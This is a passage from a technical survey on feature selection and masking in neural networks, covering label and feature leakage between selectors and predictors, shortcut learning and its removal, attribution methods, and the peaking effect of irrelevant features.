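EVAL-X is weak on very small masks because its predictor almost never trains on pictures with only a few dozen pixels. Coin tosses keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14. Part of any drop in accuracy may come from this unfamiliarity, but it can't fully explain L2X's drop, since no single pixel value identifies a digit. REAL-X also lost seven points on the digits, although its predictor trains in the same way as EVAL-X's. Its selector had probably adapted to quirks of its own predictor.

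### False correlations in clean data

Text researchers had noticed the same failure and called it degeneration. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from correlations already in the data. Beers that taste good usually smell good too, so praise for the taste predicts the rating for smell in any sample of reviews. A dash doesn't predict the rating in the original reviews, but if a selector keeps a dash when the review is negative and drops it when the review is positive, the dash predicts the rating perfectly in the text the predictor sees.

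In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to a difference between the label probabilities in the original data and those the predictor learns. If a piece of text $T$ is uninformative about the label $Y$, then $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$ in the original data. But the predictor learns $P(Y \mid T, g)$, the probability of the label given that the selector $g$ chose $T$, which can be quite different from $P(Y)$.

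In a set of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews that all contain a full stop and a comma, a review containing a full stop has a 50% chance of being positive. An untrained selector might happen to keep the full stop in 550 positive and 450 negative reviews, and the comma in the rest. Of the reviews from which the predictor then receives a full stop, 55% are positive, so it learns to treat a full stop as weak evidence of a positive label. The selector can now reduce the error by keeping more full stops from positive reviews and more commas from negative ones, which strengthens the correlation. If this continues, the predictor can eventually identify every label from the punctuation mark it receives, although the reviews themselves haven't changed.

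Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments seem to contain little sentiment.

This is weaker evidence for a code than it looks. The selector had no incentive to choose differently for positive and negative reviews. Fourteen words are often enough to identify a review, and the predictor may have memorized the roughly 30,000 reviews in the training set. Its poor results on the validation data fit that explanation. The 58% may also be low partly because the other predictor had never seen fragments.

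A second, more direct test uses a new selector, the attacker, to find text in each review that makes the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative review. Attacks on the standard system often succeeded. Some successes may not show a flaw in the predictor, though, because a review that praises a beer's appearance can also criticize its taste, and the attacker can select the criticism.

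The attacker also provides the correction. While the pair trains as usual, the predictor also learns to give every class equal probability when it receives the attacker's selections. Liu and colleagues worry that this could suppress real evidence, since a phrase such as "lovely aroma" occurs in some negative reviews. If the selector takes a phrase from a share $p$ of the positive reviews and the attacker takes it from a share $q$ of the negative ones, the predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

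$$1 - \frac{q}{2(p + q)}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, the confidence is 94%, and it never drops below 75% as long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The full stop, with $p = q = 1$, also gets 75%. The selector can therefore still use punctuation as a code, but the correction rewards real evidence more, which should move the selector toward that evidence.

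The correction seems to work in practice. With it, attacks succeeded about half the time, as one would expect if the predictor treated the attacker's selections as neutral. The table gives results for selectors that keep about 10% of a beer review. Overlap is an F1 score for agreement between the selected words and those that human annotators marked.

| Aspect | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Overlap before | Overlap after |
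|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 79.7% | 82.8% | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Aroma | 82.9% | 86.3% | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Palate | 84.7% | 86.6% | 58.7 | 62.0 |

With 20% or 30% of the text, accuracy rose in five of six comparisons and was unchanged in the sixth. On three sets of hotel reviews, accuracy changed by at most half a point, while overlap improved on all three. Each text result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

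### Label leakage and feature leakage

A low attack rate doesn't prove that a selector hides nothing. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, ask when one can guarantee it, and define two kinds of leakage. Let $x_{\text{in}}$ be the kept values, $x_{\text{ex}}$ the hidden values and $h$ the selector's choice of parts. There is no label leakage if $h$ adds nothing about the label $y$ to what $x_{\text{in}}$ shows, which is close to the definition of no encoding given by Puli and colleagues. There is no feature leakage if

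$$p(x_{\text{ex}} \mid x_{\text{in}}) = p(x_{\text{ex}} \mid x_{\text{in}}, h),$$

so that the choice of parts reveals nothing about the hidden values.

They illustrate both with a label that is the sum of two coin flips:

| First flip | Second flip | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first flip, showing 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second flip, showing 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second flip, showing 0 | 1 |
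| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor receives a different input in each row, so it can recover both flips and the label exactly. The selector has kept only three of the eight values.

Feature leakage can also occur without label leakage. Suppose the label is 1 only when both flips are 1. A selector shows a single zero if there is one, choosing the first flip if both are zero, and otherwise shows both flips. If it shows only the second flip, the first must be 1, which is feature leakage. There is no label leakage, because a single zero already determines the label. Many people would consider that zero a good explanation.

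Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values included in that selection. This is a severe restriction. If every combination of feature values is possible and the selector must keep exactly one feature, its choice can't depend on any feature's value.

Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), works within this limit. It starts with every feature hidden and chooses the first one to reveal without using the input. Given that feature's value, it either stops or reveals another, and it can never hide a feature again. With the three coin flips, it would first reveal $c$, which determines whether $a$ or $b$ matters, and then only that coin.

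One test for leakage used ten binary features, so all 1,024 possible inputs could be listed and the highest accuracy a leak-free selector could reach calculated for each number of features kept. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data with built-in feature selection, all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

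The result for REAL-X is surprising because its predictor can't learn a code. But its selector still sees the whole input and can pick out a single zero that determines a product. In the example with two flips, such a selector keeps 1.25 flips on average, while SUWR needs 1.5 for the same perfect accuracy. The experiment's labels are built from products of pairs, so at least part of REAL-X's excess may come from this fairly harmless advantage.

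### Replacing hidden features with borrowed values

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) study what they call switch features, which affect the outcome only through the range their value falls in. For example, a café's profit might depend on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea above 20°C. Temperature matters every day, but if the selector replaces it with 0 on all warm days, the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm".

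The usual objective provably scores an explanation that leaves out the switch better than the full explanation, even if both branches use the same inputs in different ways. The earlier theorem doesn't cover that case, because it requires each branch to use a different set of inputs. The selector and predictor can leave out the switch, with no loss of accuracy, in at least as many cases as fall into its most common range. That is half of all cases if the switch is equally likely to be positive or negative. In 20 runs on each of three synthetic datasets, INVASE identified the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. REAL-X and the new method, Hide&Seek, typically identified it in all of them.

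Hide&Seek trains selector and predictor jointly but removes the telltale zero. It mixes each value $x_j$ with a value $\hat{x}_j$ from another randomly chosen case:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j.$$

The weight $m_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and the objective penalizes large weights. The penalty starts near zero and grows during training, so the networks first learn to predict and then learn to do so from less of the input. If temperature gets a low weight on a warm day, the predictor receives a plausible temperature from some other day, with no obvious sign that it is wrong.

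The two-cue example shows the effect with $B$ left out. A selector could keep $A$ when it is 1 and hide it when it is 0. If a special symbol marks the gap, it reveals that $A$ was 0, so the predictor still scores 80%. If a coin toss fills the gap, the predictor receives a 1 in three quarters of cases, and in a third of those $A$ was actually 0. Hiding $A$ then lowers the best possible accuracy to 65%.

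The example also shows that some leakage remains, because a visible 0 can only have come from a coin toss, which reveals that $A$ was 0. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the masks are all-or-nothing and the replacements follow the distribution of the hidden values given the kept ones. The coin toss meets both conditions, but the argument fails because the selector looks at a value before deciding whether to hide it. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for another way of generating replacements. In their experiments, however, Hide&Seek identified the switch and kept it visible in over 99% of cases, even when the features were highly correlated.

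### Comparisons with the whole input

Most of these results don't support the idea that less input gives better predictions. According to a survey, *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the original method of Lei and colleagues performed about as well as a model given the full text, usually while keeping no more than 30% of it. Every method that Jethani and colleagues tested was less accurate on the digits than the network given whole pictures, and L2X and BASE-X were also less accurate on the X-rays. However, Jethani and colleagues chose the sparsest setting within five points of the full network, so they weren't looking for the highest accuracy. Liu and colleagues report gains over other selectors but give no final full-text accuracy for comparison.

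The exception is a synthetic benchmark with separate training and test cases. Oosterhuis and colleagues used eleven features, 10,000 training cases and three formulas for the label, with the value of the eleventh feature determining which of two applies. They scored each model on how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Input to the predictor | Formulas 1 and 2 | Formulas 1 and 3 | Formulas 2 and 3 |
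|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| Chosen by L2X | 0.781 | 0.788 | 0.876 |
| Chosen by INVASE | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.877 |
| Chosen by REAL-X | 0.748 | 0.774 | 0.842 |
| Chosen by SUWR | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.896 |
| Only the relevant ones | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.902 |

These are large gains, and SUWR's can't come from leakage. An ideal predictor with all features would at least match the last row, so the model in the first row must have learned the task badly. Limited data is a likely reason, as in the analysis by Turgeman and Tirer, because irrelevant features give a network more opportunities to fit random patterns in the training set. The selectors also add capacity, since they bring a second network that can do part of the work, while the model with all features has only the predictor. On pictures of digits and clothing, SUWR approached the accuracy of a predictor with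 the whole picture but didn't exceed it.

Hide&Seek wasn't compared with a full-input model of equal capacity either. It scored at least 99.1% at telling 3s from 8s, but so did ordinary classifiers given the whole image. The closest thing to a fair test is varying its penalty for keeping features, since a weak penalty leaves the same two networks with nearly the whole input. Averaged over six synthetic datasets, Hide&Seek's predictions at first improved as the penalty grew and it discarded more features. In the same test, REAL-X predicted best when it kept the most features.

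## Removing shortcuts

As in the two-cue example, removing a shortcut usually lowers accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data, where the shortcut still works, and raises it only under distribution shift.

Higher accuracy on an ordinary test set is therefore weak evidence that a mask has removed a shortcut, although Dentamaro and colleagues partly attribute MUPAX's gains to removing shortcuts.

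### What an ordinary test set can show

Fixing a serious fault in a model may barely change its accuracy on an ordinary test set. One task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is to tell blond hair from dark. Most men in the training set have dark hair, so a network can treat a male face as evidence of dark hair. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) cites an ordinary network that classified 95.6% of the photographs correctly but only 47.2% of those showing blond men. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training photographs. If they are equally rare in the test set, correcting every error on them would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and a loss of half a point on everyone else would cancel the gain.

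Removing a shortcut usually lowers accuracy on familiar data, but there are exceptions. A model may give the shortcut too much weight even on such data, like the earlier model that sometimes followed the weaker of two cues. The test set may differ from the training data in a way no one noticed. A mask computed from the correct answer can also hide the shortcut only where it misleads the model, which avoids the usual loss of accuracy.

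Another exception comes from limited training data. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analyze linear models with fewer training examples than features. The target is a weighted sum of core features, and the spurious feature $s$ is another weighted sum of the same features. Removing $s$ can lower accuracy even though $s$ adds no information beyond the core features.

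Suppose that

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2,$$

and that the only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, and therefore $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0. With $s$, it can give $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which has a smaller sum of squares. But $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, so the model has in effect given $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$. The right weight is 2. Removing $s$ therefore makes the predictions worse if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, and better if it is outside that range.

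With three core features, the same removal can help some groups and hurt others. Let the target be $2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, let $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and suppose that only $z_1$ is nonzero in the single training example. The model with $s$ gives $z_2$ the correct weight of 2 but gives $z_3$ a weight of −2 instead of 2. Removing $s$ therefore hurts groups in which $z_2$ varies most and helps groups in which $z_3$ varies most. If the two vary equally and independently around zero, removing $s$ halves the average squared error, even without a shift between training and test data.

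Khani and Liang also prove that removing a spurious feature isn't guaranteed to help, even when the data is balanced so that the feature and the target are unrelated. In their experiments with neural networks, removal lowered average accuracy, and its effect on particular groups ranged from a gain of 30% to a loss of 7%. Removing one shortcut can also make a network rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair color from the CelebA task of recognizing lipstick, the network became more sensitive to earrings.

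### Why an explanation tends to keep the shortcut

The pneumonia classifier uses the hospital's metal token as a shortcut, so a faithful mask keeps the token. An ordinary explanation would remove it only if the explanation were wrong about what the model had used.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, show that the kept parts can look strange. They start with a whole CIFAR-10 image and repeatedly mask the pixel whose removal least reduces the network's confidence in its predicted class, until 5% of the pixels remain. The masks depend on the prediction, so they can't leak the correct answer.

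| Network | Whole pictures | Selected 5%, same network | Selected 5%, retrained | Random 5%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were on average slightly more confident with 95% of the picture masked than with the whole picture. Four people classified 100 of these masked pictures with 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people who see whole CIFAR-10 pictures. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a person.

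On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of a picture to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the objects are usually near the center. For a pizza, they lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. Inception v3 networks trained and tested on a selected tenth of each picture reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that border pixels are sufficient for both training and testing.

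The high accuracy of the frozen CIFAR-10 networks follows almost directly from the procedure, which preserves confidence in the predicted class and so keeps each network's prediction the same, whether right or wrong. The retrained networks are better evidence about the data. Carter and colleagues conclude from them that the sparse pixels are real statistical patterns that carry over to new pictures.

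But the choice of pixels may also reveal what the first network predicted, and a retrained network could learn to use that information. One of their results fits this explanation. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own sparse pictures correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained separately on whole pictures, classified only 25.8% of the same ones correctly. The kept pixels are apparently of little use to a network that hasn't learned how the first one chose them. But the second network had also never seen pictures this sparse, which might also explain its lower accuracy.

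Keeping only what the model relies on did not raise accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but discarding pixels at random raised accuracy on corrupted ones. Carter and colleagues trained and tested three networks on pictures with about 20% of the pixels set to zero. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary pictures but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The other two networks showed the same pattern. Random removal involved no explanation method, and it probably made the networks less dependent on any small set of pixels.

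### Planted cues

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a natural dataset, which makes it hard to check whether an explanation has found them. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) therefore added their own. They took photographs of pairs of bird species and replaced the labels with random positive or negative ones. Then they altered every picture with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network with high accuracy must have been using the alteration. About 70 of the 100 networks they trained exceeded 95% accuracy.

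For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region $F$. Zhou and colleagues measure the share that does:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. None of five methods, which included LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the picture. Scores spread evenly over the picture would have given 40%. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, although the absence is just as informative about the label. For most combinations of method and alteration, the share barely rose during training, even as the network came to rely more on the alteration.

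Masks made from such maps would usually keep some of the shortcut along with some irrelevant background. Selectors trained together with their predictors were much better at finding a planted cue, so they kept it. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. With one exception, the selectors picked out the articles almost perfectly. When only half of each review had informative articles, the selectors also kept some uninformative articles from the other half, especially the selector based on Lei and colleagues' method.

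These tests measure whether an explanation marks a cue that the researchers already know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations would alert someone who doesn't know what to look for. In one dataset, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To test whether a network depended on a planted signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as dependent if it switched to the signal's class more than 85% of the time. Networks that switched less than 10% of the time served as the normal comparison.

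When the signal was known and visible, attribution maps of images containing it showed that the network depended on it. The maps were less effective when the signal was a blurred background. On images without the signal, they didn't conclusively distinguish networks that depended on it from normal ones. Attribution methods also marked signals that the network didn't use.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of three kinds of explanation helped people detect the problem if they had not been warned about possible spurious signals. With a warning, only one kind helped, and only for visible signals. That kind measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names in advance. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

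Attribution scores can look alike for a hospital tag and a diseased lung, so finding the cue isn't enough. A person or another system also has to judge that the model shouldn't rely on the tag.

### Cues that hold across environments

Methods that do remove shortcuts add information or assumptions that ordinary training lacks. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds information by training a selector on data divided into environments in which the shortcut has different strengths.

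In one example, accuracy alone can't identify the right feature. The first of three binary features causes the label, the second is an effect of the label, and the third depends on the other two. Each agrees with the label 90% of the time, so training a selector for accuracy doesn't favor the cause over the other two.

In a second environment, the first feature equals 1 in 60% of cases instead of 50%. It still agrees with the label 90% of the time, whichever value it has. But when the second feature equals 1, the probability that the label is 1 rises from 90% to 92.6%, and when it equals 0, the probability that the label is 0 falls from 90% to 86.7%. Making the cause slightly more common therefore reveals which feature only accompanies the label.

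Chang and colleagues therefore require that the environment $E$ add nothing about the label once the kept words $Z$ are known:

$$Y \perp E \mid Z.$$

To enforce this, they train two predictors on the kept words, and tell only one of them which environment each review comes from. The selector minimizes

$$\mathcal L_i + \lambda\, h(\mathcal L_i - \mathcal L_e),$$

where $\mathcal L_i$ is the loss of the predictor without the environment, $\mathcal L_e$ is the loss of the one with it, and $h$ is an increasing function. If the kept words include a shortcut whose strength varies, knowing the environment helps, and the gap between the losses adds to the selector's cost.

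One test used movie reviews with added commas and full stops. The added mark matched the sentiment 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other. It matched 50% of the time in the validation data, which made it useless for predicting sentiment there, and only 10% and 30% of the time in the two halves of the test data.

| Selector | Mark useless | Mark mostly reversed | Test reviews in which it kept the mark |
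|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| Invariant | 86.7% | 87.1% | 0% |

The gain under shift is large, but the comparison doesn't include reviews marked as they were in training. On those reviews, the ordinary selector would presumably do better, and dropping the mark might lower accuracy.

The method depends on having environments that differ in how often the mark matches the sentiment. If the mark had matched 80% of the time in both halves of the training data, the two predictors would have had the same loss and the selector could have kept the mark. For beer reviews, Chang and colleagues suggest using the brand as the environment, because some brands are better in appearance and others in taste. In their experiment, they instead grouped reviews by how well the other ratings predicted the one of interest, which requires having those other ratings.

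The beer results also show that accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a selector kept the relevant words. With 20 words to predict the rating for appearance, the invariant selector reached 81.3% accuracy on validation data in which the ratings were less closely related. Its overlap with the words that people had marked, measured by F1, was 53.5. An earlier method with three networks was slightly more accurate, at 82.6%, but its overlap was only 14.5 because it had mostly kept words about something other than appearance.

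### Hiding what the network found first

MaskTune removes the parts of the input that an explanation rates as most important. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first train a network normally. For each training picture, they compute an attribution map for the predicted class and hide every position that scores more than two standard deviations above the picture's average. They then train the network for one more pass over the masked pictures so that it has to use other evidence, with a low learning rate to preserve what it has already learned.

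MaskTune doesn't require anyone to label the shortcut or the groups it harms. It assumes that whatever the network found first is worth hiding, so if the network was already using the hair, MaskTune hides the hair. But it starts from the original network, so the resulting network should use a wider range of cues rather than just swap one for another.

On CelebA, accuracy for blond men rose from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. On Waterbirds, which combines cut-out birds with land or water backgrounds, accuracy for the worst group rose from 80.8% to 86.4%, while average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.0%. The starting figure of 80.8% is higher than the 60% that earlier work had reported for an ordinary network. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had first removed pictures containing both kinds of bird and corrected mislabeled species, so some of the apparent reliance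 on the background was probably due to errors in the dataset.

MaskTune also achieved small gains without any planned shift between training and test data. Compared with a standard classifier, it reduced the error rate from 9.6% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.7% to 4.8% on cats and dogs. However, these results came from multiplying the probabilities from the original and the retrained network. Combining two networks often improves accuracy by itself, as Carter and colleagues found, so these gains don't show that the network had been relying on shortcuts.

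A network trained with MaskTune receives the whole picture at test time, so its results concern only the hiding of input during training.

### Masks that the network learns

In *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025), the network learns its own masks from the class labels. A convolutional network turns a picture into grids of features at several stages, from fine detail to coarse. AIM gives each of the later stages a small module that selects which grid positions to keep. It then combines the kept features, starting with the coarsest, and classifies the picture from the result. For data with strong shortcuts, Alshami and colleagues add a target that gradually lowers the share of positions kept from 100% to 35% or 25%.

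With a target of 35%, accuracy for the worst group on Waterbirds rose from 81.6% to 92.3% when 95% of the training birds had matching backgrounds, and from 39.6% to 78.1% when all of them did. The second result is puzzling because bird and background then predict the training labels equally well. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network that must discard some features will keep those that generalize best, but here the training labels provide no way to identify them. The network may keep the bird because of its earlier training on ImageNet, or because a compact object fits within the limit on the kept area better than a background does.

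AIM also raised accuracy slightly on ordinary photographs, from 89.2% to 90.7% on a hundred ImageNet classes. It may therefore avoid the usual trade-off between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data, but the gains on the two kinds of data come from networks trained on different datasets. AIM also adds layers to the network, so the masks may not be what raised accuracy. A better control would keep the added layers and leave every position visible.

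AIM's masking may also let background information through, because it masks internal features, each of which already combines information from a large area of the picture. A feature located on the bird may carry information about the water around it. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters by comparing two networks that classify 200 bird species, both using masks from a segmentation model trained to outline the birds. Masking late features gave 90.7% accuracy on ordinary backgrounds and 74.8% on unfamiliar ones, while masking the input gave 91.4% and 88.8%.

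Their own system, iFAM, masks the input without such outlines. It uses vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let the patches exchange information through a step called attention. The first stage sees the whole picture and divides it into background and a few object parts. The second stage classifies from the object patches alone. In every layer it computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt D} + M\right)V.$$

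The first term in the brackets measures how relevant each patch is to each other patch, the softmax turns these scores into weights, and $V$ holds the information that is passed on. Aniraj and colleagues set $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity if patch $i$ or patch $j$ is outside the mask, and to zero otherwise. The softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero, so no information passes to or from a discarded patch.

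Changing a discarded patch can't affect the second stage as long as the mask stays the same. But the first stage receives the whole input, so the shape of the mask could still reveal the background or the class.

To discourage bad selections, the system uses assumptions about what object parts look like, including that the same parts recur across classes. Without these assumptions, it is an ordinary selector and predictor, with 90.3% accuracy on ordinary backgrounds and 80.2% on unfamiliar ones. With four parts and the assumptions restored, it scores 90.1% and 86.1%, so testing only on ordinary backgrounds would have missed the improvement.

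The following table compares ordinary accuracy with accuracy on shifted data or the worst-performing group. Each cell gives the figure for a standard network first, then the figure for the modified one.

| Method and data | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted or worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaskTune, hair color | 95.6% → 91.3% | 47.2% → 78.0% |
| MaskTune, Waterbirds | 94.0% → 93.0% | 80.8% → 86.4% |
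| MaskTune, nine ImageNet categories | 96.3% → 95.6% | 75.6% → 78.6% |
| iFAM, 200 bird species | 91.6% → 90.6% | 68.4% → 86.2% |
| iFAM, nine ImageNet categories | 98.1% → 97.5% | 87.1% → 91.1% |
| Random pixel removal, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% → 94.2% | 75.1% → 80.4% |

In every row, accuracy falls on ordinary pictures and rises on shifted ones. For the ImageNet categories, the shifted pictures have random backgrounds. The gain on bird species shrinks to about ten points when compared with a standard network whose pretrained layers stayed fixed, which scored 89.2% on ordinary pictures and 76.6% on shifted ones. iFAM's two stages take more computation than one, but size alone doesn't explain the result, since a larger standard network scored 90.2% on the random backgrounds, below iFAM's 91.1%.

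Aniraj and colleagues also removed parts from a finished system, which is closer to the original claim about a frozen model. The system detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one of the eight parts it had learned covered the middle of the chest, where drainage tubes often appear. A tube is a sign that someone has already diagnosed and treated the condition. When they dropped this part from every X-ray without retraining, the score for the worst group rose from 65.9 to 67.3, but the average score fell from 92.1 to 90.6. On this scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

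To choose which part to drop, a person must inspect the parts, or each removal must be tested on a validation set. Dropping a part that had captured indoor furnishings also helped on pictures of cats and dogs. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.7% for the worst group and from 84.5% to 84.7% on average. However, most dogs in the training pictures were outdoors and all the test pictures were indoors, so even the average measured performance under distribution shift.

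### Discarding single patches

Vision transformers can also process a picture from which some patches are simply missing, so there is no need to fill the gaps with grey or black. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to look for shortcuts. Their network cuts a picture into 196 patches, also called tokens. They discard one at a time and record how much the probability of the correct class falls:

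$$\delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}.$$

One ratio divides the average influence of the patches outside a box drawn around the object by the average influence of those inside. A value above 1 suggests that the network relies more on the surroundings than on the object. A second ratio uses only the most influential patch outside the box and the most influential one inside, which makes it more sensitive to small features such as a watermark.

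The method uses the box to define what is relevant, so errors in the box carry over to the results. Kang and colleagues note that the ratio can mislead when a label is inconsistent or when a second relevant object lies outside the box. Discarding one patch at a time can also miss a cue that appears twice, because the network can still rely on the remaining copy. The method detects reliance on shortcuts in pictures the network already classifies correctly, but it does not remove the shortcuts or test whether accuracy would improve without them.

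### Text models in a new domain

Shortcuts in text are harder to outline with a box, and researchers more often test models on a different source of text. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained sentiment models on one kind of review, such as movie reviews, and tested them on others, such as restaurant reviews, without further training. A model that classifies from only a few selected words should do better on the new kind of review if the selection removes cues peculiar to the original kind.

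They tested two designs. HardKuma trains a selector and a predictor together. FRESH computes attributions from a model trained on full text, keeps the top-scoring words and trains a new classifier on them. They compared each design with a full-text model of the same general type, using F1 averaged over classes.

HardKuma scored lower than the full-text model on all six datasets when both were trained and tested on the same domain. In 12 tests on a new domain, it scored higher in three and lower in nine. The difference was not statistically significant in nine of the 12, so a small part of the text was often nearly as good as all of it. Some losses were large. When trained on Yelp reviews and tested on movie reviews, the full-text model scored 84.5 and HardKuma scored 73.3.

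The biggest gain over a full-text model, from 41.0 to 47.2, came when a HardKuma model trained on movie reviews classified Yelp reviews from 3.1% of the text. Random guessing would score about 50 on two equally common classes, so neither model seems to have learned anything from movie reviews that helped on Yelp reviews. A stronger type of full-text model, used in the FRESH comparison, scored 91.0 on the same task.

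With its best attribution method, FRESH beat its full-text model in one of the 12 tests, by 88.1 to 87.9. Its worst result was a drop from 86.8 to 59.3, for a model trained on Yelp and tested on short movie reviews.

These mixed results are to be expected from selectors trained only for accuracy in the first domain. A model trained on grocery reviews, given a musical instrument review that read "Work great and sound good", put most weight on "Work great". Models trained on reviews of instruments or digital music put more on "sound good". A word can be rare in one domain and useful in another without being a shortcut, and a selector that learned to ignore it in the first domain discards good evidence in the second.

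## Removing content that distracts the model

Masking can also raise accuracy when there is no shortcut and no difference between training and test data. The removed content may be irrelevant material that an ideal predictor would ignore but that affects a real model's answer, so removing it prevents the mistake. In the two-cue example, one model sometimes followed the weaker cue, and removing that cue raised the model's accuracy from 74% to 80%.

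### Too many features for the data

A model may mishandle irrelevant content because it had too few examples to learn what to ignore, as in the analysis by Turgeman and Tirer. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) explains that when the number of training examples is fixed, adding features can eventually make a classifier worse, so its error first falls and then rises. Researchers call this peaking, or the Hughes phenomenon, after a 1968 paper by Hughes.

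The earlier example with three coin flips shows how this happens. The label copies $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, with a 10% chance of error. Suppose a learner keeps a table with one entry for every combination of feature values. For each entry, it predicts the more common label among the matching training examples, and it guesses if there is a tie or no example. We spread the training examples as evenly as possible over the entries. We then add coins that are unrelated to the label.

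| Features | Accuracy, 24 examples | Accuracy, 240 examples |
|---|---|---|
| a only | at most 70% | at most 70% |
| a, b and c | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| a, b, c and one useless coin | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| a, b, c and two useless coins | 74.0% | 89.8% |
| a, b, c and three useless coins | 62.0% | 87.8% |

With 24 examples and the three useful features, each of the table's eight entries has three examples, and the majority label matches the better guess 97.2% of the time. Adding three useless coins increases the table to 64 entries, of which 40 are empty. The learner's estimates get worse because each one is based on fewer examples, and *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) explains peaking the same way. *Supervised Classification* (2017) gives the rough rule that more complex classifiers deteriorate sooner as features are added.

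The effect occurs even with methods reputed to resist it. *Rapid, Machine-Learned Resource Allocation* (2011) used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to decide which gamma-ray bursts deserved telescope time. Adding even a few randomly generated features noticeably lowered its average performance over 100 trials, each with new random features.

Feature selection helps when data are scarce and the selection method can identify the useless features. The second condition can be hard to meet. In the example, $c$ on its own is unrelated to the label, just like the useless coins, so a method that ranks features one at a time would discard it and limit accuracy to 70%. With 24 examples, that is worse than keeping all three useful features and two useless ones.

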